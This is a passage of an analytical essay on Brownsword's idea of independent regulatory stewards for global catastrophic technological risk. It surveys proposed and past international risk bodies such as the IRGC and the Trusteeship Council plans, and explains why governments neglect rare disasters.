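# Regulatory stewards for global catastrophic technological risk: independence from politics and the Rule of Law

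## What is a regulatory steward, and what would it protect?

A regulatory steward is a public body, or a member of one, whose job is to prevent technology from damaging the conditions that all human life and society depend on. It is called a steward because it looks after something that belongs to everyone. The idea comes from Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he argued that protecting those conditions may take new international laws and agencies. He thought the people who run the agencies should have some independence from politics but remain subject to the Rule of Law, the ideal that officials use power only under authorising rules, do not use it arbitrarily, and answer for how they use it.

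Brownsword uses "stewardship" to mean both a duty and an office. He thinks every regulator has the duty, whether national or international, public or private. The office belongs to a dedicated body whose only duty is stewardship. He wants its mission to be this narrow because international agencies with several objectives often put trade ahead of human rights and the environment.

### Catastrophic risk and technology

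Most writers discuss these harms as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a world scale, but they define them differently. A common threshold is the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people. Some writers set no figure and require only serious damage to human well-being across the world. Existential risk is a narrower category. Brownsword (2025), in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's account of it, which covers the extinction of humanity and any collapse of civilisation from which humanity could not recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would meet the common threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

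A catastrophic risk is technological when the harm would come from something people made, whether through accident, misuse or even intended use. Ord contrasts such risks with natural ones like asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions. The distinction is not always clear, since aeroplanes can spread a natural virus, but it matters for law. Unlike an asteroid strike, a technological risk depends on someone's decision to build or release a technology, and a rule or licence can govern that decision.

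### Three tiers of responsibility

Brownsword criticises present-day regulation for having neither foundations nor hierarchy. Regulators treat every guiding principle as open to reasonable dispute, and they weigh rights, interests and policies against one another without a settled order of priority. In *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021), he illustrates the problem with two reports by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. In one, on non-invasive prenatal testing, the Council weighed pregnant women's interest in informed choice against the interests of disabled people and future children in equality and inclusion, and recommended a fairly restrictive approach. Brownsword finds this recommendation reasonable, but he argues that a much more permissive one would have been just as reasonable, and that nobody who only balances interests can explain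 why one is better than the other.

The Council's other report, on genome editing and human reproduction, looks similar at first, but it also considers that editing might inadvertently lead to human extinction, or might rescue humans who had wrecked the conditions of their own existence. Brownsword does not treat these possibilities as further interests to weigh.

Brownsword therefore sorts regulators' responsibilities into three tiers. The most important is to maintain the commons, by which he means the preconditions for any human community. The second is to respect the fundamental values that give a particular community its identity. In many states these are human rights and human dignity, though states interpret them differently. The third is the everyday work of finding an acceptable balance between legitimate interests, such as deciding how far to hold internet companies liable for what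 their users post. The second and third tiers may differ from place to place, but the commons is the same for all humans, and he calls the duty to protect it non-negotiable.

A responsibility in a higher tier always outranks one in a lower tier. Philosophers call this order lexical, as in a dictionary, where second letters affect the order of words only when the first letters match. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which override ordinary policy arguments. Brownsword treats a community's constitutive values as trumps in this sense, and humanity's interest in the commons as a "super-trump" above them.

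### What the commons contains

The commons has three parts. The existence conditions are what human bodies need: oxygen, food, water, shelter, protection against contagious disease and assault, and the natural ecosystem that supplies much of this. The agency conditions are what people need to choose their own ends and form their own identity, including some self-esteem, some trust in other people and enough predictability to make plans. The conditions of moral agency are what people need to form a view of the right thing to do and act on it.

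Brownsword uses novels to distinguish the parts. In Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, human existence is in danger. In George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people survive but have less agency. To illustrate moral agency, Brownsword borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong and hardly notice the laws. These Athenians cannot explain why their conduct is good. Brownsword concludes that they are not moral beings because they depend too much on the laws to behave well.

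The commons is therefore wider than global catastrophic risk. A system of total surveillance could destroy the conditions of agency without killing anyone. The drafters of a steward's founding treaty would have to choose between a mandate that used the threshold of a tenth of the population, which would exclude such a system, and a mandate to protect the whole commons, which would cover it and much else.

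Brownsword's argument that everyone should accept the priority of the commons starts from the facts that humans have biological needs and can pursue plans. Their plans often clash, but all of them depend on a setting in which planning is possible, and that setting favours no plan over another. So anyone who values anything has reason to value the commons.

The argument is strong, but it directly establishes only that each person has reason to want these conditions for herself, for as long as she needs them. To derive a duty to protect them for strangers and for people not yet born, Brownsword relies on agents who "reason impartially", which a selfish agent could refuse to do. He has also come to worry about people who believe they have no stake in civilised life, whom argument alone will not restrain.

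### The commons and the legal global commons

Brownsword's commons differs from the global commons of international law, which are areas or resources outside any state's sovereignty, such as the high seas, the deep seabed and outer space. His commons is a set of conditions that people can damage from anywhere, including a laboratory in a capital city. A dispute between two companies over a patch of the deep seabed takes place in the legal global commons but may be only about money. The two ideas overlap where, for instance, the state of the oceans affects the planet's habitability.

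Brownsword and Somsen, in *Law, Innovation and Technology*, an introduction to the journal's 2021 volume, warn of the fragility of "the global commons". The term can mislead, because they plainly mean more than the high seas. States have agreed special rules for places that none of them owns, but those rules give nobody authority over a laboratory on national soil, where a steward's role would conflict with state sovereignty.

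### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory asks for permission to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. In this invented example, the chance that the virus escapes and kills 800 million people is one in ten million, and the project would produce patents, scientific knowledge and skilled jobs worth a billion dollars. An economist multiplies the deaths by their probability and gets 80 expected deaths. At ten million dollars a life, they cost 800 million dollars. The benefits exceed this cost by 200 million dollars, so she recommends approval.

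A regulator who follows Brownsword first asks whether the project threatens the commons. Protection against contagious disease is among the existence conditions, and a lethal worldwide epidemic would be among the clearest breaches of them. Patents, knowledge and jobs belong to the balance of interests, so no amount of them can outweigh the threat. The regulator refuses permission unless the laboratory can remove the danger, and does so before considering the billion dollars or the community's values. Those values might have supported either decision, since one country may prize freedom of research and another may object to infecting ferrets.

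But one in ten million is a small chance, and the refusal shows how demanding the ranking is. Almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster, so a regulator who counted every such possibility as a threat to the commons would license almost nothing. The ranking therefore needs a threshold, and Brownsword doesn't give one when he sets out the tiers.

The closest thing to a regulatory steward appears in a 2012 article by Beyleveld and Brownsword, *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*. They consider a regulator who knows only that the probability of harm lies somewhere between zero and one. They argue that this regulator can rationally take preventive measures if he judges that the feared harm would be worse than needlessly losing the technology's benefits. They distinguish this from the familiar precautionary principle,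 and they agree with critics who think it irrational to restrict an activity without weighing what people would give up. Their regulator still compares outcomes, and he does so without probabilities only because he has none. Whether a bare logical possibility of harm is enough to start this reasoning depends, in their view, on the kind of uncertainty he faces.

In the flu case, the economist claims to have a probability. If the regulator believes her, the 2012 principle does not apply. But he may well doubt her, because no laboratory has a record long enough to support odds of one in ten million, and that doubt would give him a respectable reason to refuse.

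The case is harder if the research would speed up a vaccine and the virus already circulates in birds, where it could acquire the same mutations unaided. Protecting the commons is then a reason both for and against the research, because the benefit is also protection against contagious disease. Brownsword concedes in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* that his ranking does not resolve conflicts within a tier. Comparing worst outcomes does not help much either, because both are pandemics. The regulator is back to balancing and has to estimate which course leaves humanity safer, although patents and jobs still do not count.

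Genome editing was similarly two-sided in the Nuffield Council's report, and so is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Brownsword warns that a failed technical fix could make the existence conditions worse, and that a successful one could narrow people's freedom to act. He would let regulators compromise one condition of the commons to save a more important one, but he does not rank the conditions. Much of a steward's work would probably involve cases like these. Applicants would also have a strong incentive to present their projects as contributions to human survival.

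### Some independence, and no exemption

The claim about independence is a single sentence near the end of the 2019 article. Because politics tends to have short horizons, the stewards should have "some independence from the political branch", but they are still subject to the Rule of Law's demands for accountability and justification. Accountability here means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A culture of justification is a legal order in which those who exercise public power must defend every use of it with reasons.

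Brownsword does not specify how much independence "some" is, whether stewards should set their own objectives or only choose the means to objectives that others have set, or whom they would answer to. The two halves of the sentence are also in tension. Making stewards answer to governments may bring back the governments' short horizons, but stewards who answer to nobody are outside the Rule of Law. He is not confident about the remedy, and expects even an ideal design to fail unless the culture of international relations supports it.

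### Who decides what belongs to the commons?

The main difficulty with the scheme is deciding how to classify an interest, because the classification determines how far it is protected. For example, if people need privacy to act as independent agents, it belongs to the commons, and no majority may bargain it away except to protect a more important part of the commons. A community may instead adopt privacy as one of its own fundamental values. Or privacy may be an ordinary interest, in which case the protection it deserves can change with social habits. Brownsword describes all three possibilities without choosing between them.

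His test is that the commons contains what every agent needs, whatever her plans or moral outlook. He admits that applying the test will not be mechanical, and he expects controversy. He does not mind whether an item is classed as a condition of existence or of agency, as long as it is essential to one or the other.

The test works well for breathable air. It works less well for "sufficient" trust, self-esteem or predictability, because everyone needs some of each but political parties disagree about how much. Since anything inside the commons gets absolute priority, whoever decides what belongs in it has great power over everything outside. Independent stewards who made that decision would in effect be setting their own mandate.

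In 2019 Brownsword proposed that courts help check whether technological measures respect the commons. By 2025 he had gone further, writing that in an ideal world there would be institutions charged with stewardship, and ordinary courts would refer questions about the commons to them. No such institutions exist. Until they do, he argues, any person or group should be free to raise these questions before any governing body, including any court, and the court arguably has a responsibility to decide them.

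Brownsword's example is the April 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland's weak response to climate change breached the applicants' right to respect for private and family life. Given the poor state of international governance, he prefers the majority's result to the dissent, but he faults the majority's reasoning. He thinks the judges should have openly recognised that human rights presuppose a habitable environment, and that this precondition binds states whether or not any community has recognised it. He similarly complains that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not separate human rights from the conditions they presuppose, so a claimant who fears an existential threat from AI may have to base her case on privacy and data protection.

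This addresses where people can take a dispute about the commons, but not how judges should resolve it. Courts in different countries could easily draw different boundaries, and no higher authority would reconcile the results.

### From 2011 to 2025

Brownsword was writing about stewardship well before 2019. *Rights, responsibility and stewardship* (Brownsword, 2009) is about human genetics and how regulators could support health care while respecting a community's guiding values when some people put private rights first and others the public good. *Responsible Regulation* (Brownsword, 2011) is an article on prudence, precaution and stewardship. He cites the 2011 article twice in 2019, when he introduces the commons and when he claims some independence for the stewards, so he evidently saw the later argument as a continuation.

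In 2024 Brownsword still separated three levels of responsibility, with the shared conditions of human life at the deepest, but the contents of that level have changed. In 2025 he writes of "foundational conditions" and lists respect for planetary boundaries (the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay safe for people), peaceful co-existence, and a context that supports human agency. He refers readers to his 2023 and 2024 books for the details. Peaceful co-existence now has its own entry, whereas in 2019 protection against assault was one of the existence conditions. Moral agency no longer has a separate entry. Perhaps he means agency in general to cover it, but a steward working from the newer list would have a weaker basis for objecting to Vallor's contented Athenians. The change makes little difference for pandemics and other threats to survival.

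In 2019 he assigned responsibilities to regulators, public and private. By 2025 he had also given responsibilities to the people they govern, including questioning whether those in power are respecting the foundational conditions. He has neither withdrawn nor developed his claim about the independence of stewards. In the 2025 article he argues for having stewards and gives the courts an interim role, but he does not say how far politicians should be able to direct the stewards once they exist.

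## What international risk organisations have been proposed or tried?

Brownsword leaves the design of his stewards open, but he cites three earlier works on governing catastrophic risk. One proposes a treaty on emerging technologies, another calls for international rules on all of bioengineering, and the third suggests a Global Risk Organisation. Other writers have proposed expert panels, and two UN secretaries-general wanted a dormant UN council to look after shared resources. One general risk council opened in Switzerland and lasted twenty years. Most of the proposals give more detail about what a body would study than about who could overrule it.

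### A treaty on emerging technologies

Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Wilson, a law graduate working with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk at the time and that the other two would do so later. He argued that existing law either omitted these technologies or regulated them too weakly, so any country was more or less free to develop them without safeguards.

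The gap is clearest in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but permits peaceful research, and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety deals mainly with modified organisms that cross borders. Neither agreement fits well with cases like the 2011 experiments in which scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread easily among ferrets. Many of their colleagues defended the work as a way to prepare in case the virus mutated naturally.

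Wilson also discusses the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose opponents went to court because they feared it could destroy the Earth. They struggled to get a court to consider the case, and Wilson thinks judges are poorly placed to deal with scientific threats that are both improbable and enormous. He also suspects bias in the risk assessment, which was done by scientists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. This is a good reason to have someone outside the project assess the risk. Ordinary courts may also struggle to supervise a steward, because they would face the same kind of evidence.

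Wilson's treaty would adopt the precautionary principle and leave decisions to a body of experts. It would also regulate scientists, set safeguards for laboratories, give the public access to information and a chance to participate, and create a mechanism to oversee scientific publication. An expert who blocks a paper is censoring a scientist, and may be unable to justify the decision in public without revealing the dangerous details.

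The precautionary principle would add to the experts' discretion. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, discuss a paradox in the usual versions, which can hold back risky research even when it is the only route to a solution. They also note that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version for catastrophes, which he then admitted was "lamentably vague". His version does not specify how much evidence is needed to apply it or how much weight regulators should give to costs.

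Much depends on who picks the experts and who can reverse their decisions. Wilson's plan covers the composition of the expert body and includes a review mechanism. But review protects the public from the experts only if someone outside the body conducts it and can overturn their decisions. A periodic review that only updated the treaty as technology changes would be useful, but it would not provide that protection.

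*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers who could start the treaty process. One candidate is the UN Environment Programme, which helped to establish the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and already works on biosafety, nanotechnology and geoengineering. Wilson and Baum doubt that its mandate covers an engineered virus or artificial intelligence, and they lean towards a new international body that would begin by exploring the technologies' benefits, risks and ethics.

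### Rules for all of bioengineering

In *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, Baum and Wilson (2013) made a moral argument for a narrower proposal, a single international regime that covers bioengineering comprehensively. Weapons and biosafety fall under different treaties. Bioengineering is "dual-use" because the same advance can help or harm. Baum and Wilson distinguish accidents, such as the apparent escape of foot-and-mouth disease through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007, from deliberate attacks, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

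Baum and Wilson's moral argument is that a life has the same value wherever and whenever someone lives it. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so they argue that people who do or regulate this research should make preventing such a catastrophe their top priority. This resembles Brownsword's ranking, except that they measure risks as the economist did in the flu example.

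Baum and Wilson point out that bioengineering can reduce other catastrophic risks, for example through algae that absorb carbon dioxide and produce fuel. A regulator who took their approach would have to compare the danger of the algae with the danger of climate change, and a body that only knew about biology could not do that well. Their argument therefore seems to support a broader mandate than the one they ask for. They also argue for a regime, meaning a set of international rules, but national governments could apply those rules without a steward, as they do with many treaties.

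### Bodies that would monitor and advise

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong suggested a Global Risk Organisation in *Global Challenges* (2015), a report on twelve risks to civilisation for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. They wanted governments to explore creating one, initially only to monitor risks. Its main attraction is that states would give up very little by agreeing to it. The suggestion is brief and leaves negotiators to decide how to choose the organisation's leaders and review their work.

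The body would only monitor "at first", which implies that it might later do more. Its founders would find it easier to write limits into its constitution before it had any powers to defend, even though a body that only monitors may not seem to need much supervision. Pamlin and Armstrong had reason to care about this, because one of their twelve risks is bad future global governance.

Supporters of an Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks have worked out a much more detailed plan. The UN General Assembly could create the panel by resolution, without a treaty. It would cover risks that could end civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. Volunteer experts would review published research and describe each risk under the same headings, so that readers could compare a pandemic with a nuclear war. They would report disagreements instead of trying to reach a consensus. They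 could recommend policies but not impose them.

Each participating country would send one delegate to an assembly. The delegates would elect a chair, three vice-chairs and a five-member board for each working group. Each board would include members from both developed and developing economies. A separate team would organise expert review of every report, and the panel would publish the reviewers' comments.

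Governments would keep tight control of the process. A proposed topic would need the approval of 90 per cent of the delegates who voted, and every line of a report's summary for policymakers would need 90 per cent endorsement. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 of them could block a proposed report on artificial intelligence. If only 50 voted, six could block it. The developed countries with representatives on a working group's board would also pay for its staff. The experts would therefore be clearly accountable to governments, but they could write only what nearly every government would accept.

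Another objection is that politicians who campaign against global institutions could use an international panel of experts as a target, and that a domestic policy on pandemics or AI might lose support because the panel had recommended it. Climate policy became a partisan issue during the IPCC's lifetime, but that could easily have happened without the IPCC, so its experience doesn't settle the matter.

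In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, a plan for UN reform, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019) proposed another advisory body with more distance from governments. It would be permanent and technical, and at arm's length from the UN's legislative organs. It would use the insurance industry's methods to assess catastrophic risks and publish its own reports. In their view, the IPCC is a precedent, because governments nominate its experts but the experts serve as individuals.

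This plan is also more specific about funding, which most of the others neglect. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the World Health Organization received 467 million dollars in mandatory contributions from its members in 2015 and 1,857 million in gifts earmarked for particular purposes. An agency that gets three quarters of its income from earmarked gifts cannot freely choose its priorities. They propose that every state pay the UN a fixed share of its national income. At 0.1 per cent, this would have raised about 80 billion dollars in 2017.

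They would also create a world parliamentary assembly to debate catastrophic risks and make recommendations. National parliaments would choose its 579 members at first, and voters would later elect them directly. A steward could then answer to a body other than governments. But elected members might also think short-term, and the large states that would have to pay for the reformed UN have good reason to resist it.

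Fisher and Sandberg think that schemes for governing catastrophic risk should start from the risks, whereas most start from a favoured form of government that reformers then try to apply to the world. They derive five conditions from the risks, which interact and can change suddenly. Those who govern must recognise the limits of prediction and control, decide quickly and flexibly, combine monitoring with action, cooperate across borders, and prepare for shocks they cannot foresee. A Global Risk Organisation that only monitored would fail the third condition unless somebody else acted on its warnings. The proposed panel would take about a year to draft a report and several more months to have it reviewed, which may be acceptable for a study of supervolcanoes but not for a new virus.

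### A new job for the Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council, one of the six principal organs of the United Nations, supervised the government of trust territories, most of them former colonies. It suspended its work in 1994 after the last territory, Palau, became independent. Because the Council still had a place in the UN Charter but no remaining work, reformers began to suggest other things it might hold in trust.

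In *Our Global Neighbourhood* (1995), the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of public figures, proposed that the UN Trusteeship Council look after the atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national jurisdiction, and the related systems that support human life. The Council would also administer treaties on issues such as climate change and biodiversity. Most of what it would look after is legally part of the global commons, but the life-support systems are close to Brownsword's existence conditions.

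Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, proposed in his 1997 reform programme that the Trusteeship Council become the forum in which member states jointly exercised trusteeship over the global environment and common areas. António Guterres's *Our Common Agenda* (2021) focused more on future generations. It proposed that the Council deliberate on their behalf, include people from outside government, and advise on global public risks.

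None of these plans has succeeded. World leaders agreed at a 2005 summit that the Council should be deleted from the Charter, but states have not done this. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, came with a declaration on future generations but did not give the Council the role Guterres had wanted. In 2026 the Council still exists but has no territories to supervise.

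The Charter is a large part of the problem, because amending it requires ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Those five are also the only states left on the Trusteeship Council, because the other seats depended on there being trust territories. Unless an amendment also changed the membership, only the American, British, Chinese, French and Russian governments would sit on the council guarding humanity's shared resources. The old Council did have powers that would suit a steward, such as receiving petitions from people in the trust territories and sending missions to the territories.

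### What existing law already covers

The case for a new body depends partly on what existing ones do. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the treaties, international organisations and expert networks that deal with each of eight hazards. Rhodes and Kemp first prepared the map in 2019, so parts of it are old. They produced both versions for the Global Challenges Foundation.

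They found that international law covers several hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately, because the institutions often have no clear way to enforce it. Solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI had little or no coverage. Membership and mandates were fragmented within and between hazards, and no central body had the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

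States have banned both chemical and biological weapons in terms broad enough to cover new scientific discoveries, but the chemical weapons ban has much more institutional support. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects facilities and has about 500 staff and an annual budget of around 70 million euros. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and very little capacity to follow scientific advances. It has no verification system because negotiations to create one failed in the early 2000s. Academies and research institutes voluntarily track some scientific advances, but Rhodes and Kemp warn that their efforts can lack the legitimacy of a formal process.

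Asteroid risk is better managed. Scientists and space agencies find and track asteroids, share their data, study how to deflect one, and report to a UN committee that any member state can join. This arrangement works with very little formal power, although it depends heavily on a few partners such as NASA. It is probably not a good model for technological risk, because a laboratory or company has something to lose when a regulator finds its work dangerous, while nobody profits from an approaching asteroid.

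Rhodes and Kemp found that no international law directly governed the development of AI with human-level abilities, and that companies and expert groups were filling the gap themselves. In a 2017 survey of 45 projects to build such systems, only 15 were directly involved in safety research. This part of their review now looks the most dated, since the Council of Europe has agreed a convention on AI and several writers have proposed international AI agencies.

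The absence of a central body does not prove that the world needs one. Fisher and Sandberg cite Adriana Abdenur, an adviser to the UN, who argues that strengthening existing institutions is more effective and legitimate than creating new ones. They reject her view as dangerous because they think institutions built for orderly problems cannot cope with risks that interact. Both positions have some support in the map. Fragmentation is a weakness, and an agency for each hazard would not fix it. But a biological weapons treaty with inspectors and a few hundred staff would probably do more for human safety than a general organisation that could only monitor risks.

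### The International Risk Governance Council

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) is useful evidence because it actually existed. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) recount its history in *The International Risk Governance Council*. Granger Morgan chaired its scientific council and Marie-Valentine Florin ran the organisation for years. Because they are insiders, their account is more persuasive on the IRGC's difficulties than on its achievements.

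The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) grew out of informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. They set it up in Geneva in 2003 as a non-profit foundation, with help from the Swiss government. It brought experts together and published reports on subjects from nanotechnology to space debris, but it could not make rules or inspect anyone. A foundation board, first chaired by a Portuguese government minister, made the decisions, and a scientific and technical council drew up the programme of work.

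Until 2012, two Swiss government bodies funded the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), along with companies that included the reinsurer Swiss Re and the energy firms EDF and E.ON. The governments of Austria, the United States, China and South Korea also gave money or help in kind. IRGC's concept note *Emerging risks* (2010) lists "independent, authoritative information" among the things the council aimed to provide. It also warns that concentrated economic interests often oppose early measures against a risk. Some of the council's funders had large commercial interests in the energy questions it studied.

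Morgan and colleagues do not report that any funder interfered, and a mixture of donors may have protected the council from each of them. They do describe the board backing away from a difficult subject. In 2010 the council's experts finished a report on solar radiation management (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). They argued that scientists should study it because a desperate country might one day try it alone. The board was not comfortable publishing something so controversial as an official report, so it appeared under its authors' names. The council later handled a few other disputed topics the same way, including small nuclear reactors in a 2015 opinion piece.

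Signed reports are a sensible compromise for a discussion forum, because they let experts speak without committing everyone else. A steward that grants or refuses licences could not use them, because it would have to take official positions on the subjects that made the IRGC's board uneasy.

Morgan and colleagues admit that its influence is hard to measure. Professional guidelines cite its framework for governing risk, and Chinese researchers have applied it to problems from pollution to campus bullying. Advisers at the OECD and the European Union adapted its recommendations. Liu Yanhua, a Chinese vice minister, sat on its board and later used its approach when he chaired China's expert committee on climate change. A former OECD director called it "the scout before the caravan", meaning that it explored the ground and left others to write the rules. But it struggled to get involved when a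 risk crossed borders and several institutions had to cooperate, and governments did not readily invite it to advise on national regulation. Some people also thought it was slowing innovation.

In 2012, after the Swiss government had reviewed the value of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), the council's secretariat moved to the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a federal university that then provided most of its funding. But the IRGC was now an academic unit that worked like a think tank and wrote for an international audience, and it struggled to find additional support. Its leaders considered merging it with other Swiss organisations, then decided to close it. It stopped operating in 2023, and its remaining assets went to an energy laboratory at the Paul Scherrer Institute, another Swiss federal body.

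The IRGC closed because too few people were willing to pay for it. No government suppressed it, and nothing in this history suggests that an industry captured it. A body that can only persuade has no statutory right to funding, and its benefits are spread so widely that no single country has much reason to fund it. Morgan and colleagues know of no organisation that has taken over its role as a neutral international meeting place, although they mention a newer network of risk experts and a global risk report from the UN.

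### How the designs compare

The table sets the proposals beside the one council that opened. "Open" means that the proposal leaves the matter for later decision.

| Body | Mandate | Powers | Appointment | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's treaty | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI | Binding rules, expert decisions, oversight of laboratories and publication | Treaty rules on the expert body's composition | Review mechanism, public participation |
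| Baum and Wilson's regime | All bioengineering | International rules, with no particular agency | Open | Open |
| Global Risk Organisation | Global catastrophic risks | Monitoring at first | Open | Open |
| Panel on catastrophic risks | Collapse of civilisation and human extinction | Reports and recommendations | Election by government delegates | Expert reviewers, then 90 per cent of delegates |
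| Lopez-Claros and colleagues' advisory body | Current and emerging catastrophic risks | Public reports and advice to the UN | Experts serving as individuals, on the IPCC's example | Debate in UN bodies |
| Trusteeship Council plans | Shared areas and the environment, later future generations | Treaty administration in 1995, mainly deliberation and advice in 2021 | Mainly governments, with outsiders in the 2021 version | Open |
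| IRGC, 2003–2023 | Emerging and systemic risks | Meetings and reports | Private foundation with its own board | Swiss government review, and funders who could leave |

Independence is least certain in the Global Risk Organisation and in Baum and Wilson's regime, because nobody has yet decided who would hold office. The Trusteeship Council plans are clearer, but they mostly put governments in charge. The panel's experts would have some freedom in what they wrote but very little in publishing it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues come closest to describing a body with both distance from governments and a secure income, but its independence would constrain governments little because they could ignore its advice.

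Accountability is more urgent for Wilson's treaty than for the others because his experts could restrict what scientists do and publish. Scientists would need to know where to appeal if the experts suppressed a paper, and governments would need to know whether they could dismiss experts they disagreed with, so a general promise of review would not be enough.

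## Why should a steward be independent of politics?

Brownsword's only reason for keeping stewards at some distance from politics is that politicians have short horizons. Other writers explain in more detail why governments neglect rare disasters, and they identify several causes. Independence deals well with one of them, a government's habit of abandoning its own plans, but does much less about the others. Its drawback is that it can leave experts to decide how much risk a society will accept, though they have no better claim than voters to make that decision.

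### Why governments neglect rare disasters

Elections are the most familiar cause of short-term thinking in politics. Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, observes that because democracy gives politicians power for a limited time, they have few incentives to develop policies that will succeed, if at all, after the next election. The time limit is there for a good reason, to restrain the winners from using their power arbitrarily. But a minister who pays for a pandemic safeguard this year may leave office long before it is useful, and if it works, it may go unnoticed.

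Many of the people who would benefit from safety rules are not yet born, so they cannot vote out politicians who neglect their interests. Living voters may care about their grandchildren, but Barrett and Schmidt point out in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people, unlike most other groups, cannot advocate for themselves. The companies that would have to pay for safety rules can lobby now. The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) describes lobbying on these questions as one-sided, because the costs of regulation fall on a few industries and regulators while the benefits spread across everyone.

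Most of the benefits of preventing a catastrophe also go to other countries. The institute's researchers estimated that insurance against a technological catastrophe would be worth at least 200 billion dollars a year to the world. They valued all future economic activity at more than 2,000 trillion dollars and assumed a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe this century that would destroy a tenth of that value. The probability came from participants at a 2008 conference, so the estimate is rough. On that estimate, a country with 1 per cent of the world's output would receive about 2 billion dollars of the yearly benefit, so it would lose money if it bought complete protection for the whole world at 3 billion a year.

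Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that people also misjudge rare catastrophes because they have no experience of them. In the tragedy of the commons, by contrast, many people deplete a shared resource, but societies can learn from the damage and organise to stop it. People estimate a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of these catastrophes. Their concern also fails to keep pace with the number of victims, an effect that psychologists call mass numbing. Nor does the threat of punishment or loss deter the people who create the risk. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, an earlier talk at the OECD, Wiener (2010) explained that these people may expect a bailout, or that the disaster may destroy the institutions involved.

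The public often worries more than experts do about dangers that have recently been in the news, such as terrorism, but Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes. A government that follows public opinion will then do too little about them, even if it is honest and competent.

British risk planning fits this account. The government added volcanic ash to its national risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s showed the danger. Toby Ord (2021) gives this example in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, which also includes research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon on Britain's preparations for disease. Before COVID-19, the public risk register put the possible deaths from emerging infectious diseases at up to 100. Hilton and Baylon also note that preparation increases after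 a disaster and then fades, and that planners tend to prepare for a repeat of the last one.

A recent disaster may not do much to increase prevention, even while people remember it. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a model in which a climate disaster makes voters more worried about the future but also destroys output and forces the country to rebuild. Voters want more prevention just when the government has less money for it. This is a theoretical result about climate policy, but a country recovering from a pandemic could easily be in the same position.

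Experts could warn of dangers that experience does not reveal, but they have reasons to keep quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn of unlikely, large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. Secure tenure might make a steward's staff more willing to speak up, but it would not ensure that anyone listened. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models an expert who cares only about social welfare and advises many people who each contribute to a shared harm. When there are enough of them, they ignore the expert and act on what they already believed, probably because each suspects the expert of exaggerating to change their behaviour. If Colo is right, a perfectly independent steward that could only advise might fail because people would know it was acting for the public good and discount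 its warnings.

Stone (2009) notes that models of redistribution generally find that majorities spend too much, but he argues that democracies provide too little insurance against risk. He attributes this to risks specific to individuals, so his argument may apply better to floods than to a catastrophe that threatens everyone. The argument that democracies neglect global catastrophes therefore depends mainly on short terms of office, lack of experience with such catastrophes, and benefits that go to other countries.

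### Plans that governments abandon

Sometimes a government decides to act and then changes its mind. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million in the year the government applies it and brings an expected benefit of $15 million a year later, such as a one in a thousand chance of avoiding a $15 billion loss. The government gives full weight to costs and benefits in the current year and multiplies those in every later year by 0.6.

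A year before the plan starts, both the cost and the benefit are in the future. The plan is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3, so the government adopts it. When the year comes, the cost is immediate but the benefit is still in the future. The plan is now worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1, so the government drops it. It has learned nothing new about the risk, and the reversal doesn't require an election. The government may adopt the same plan for the following year, sincerely intending to act, and then drop it again.

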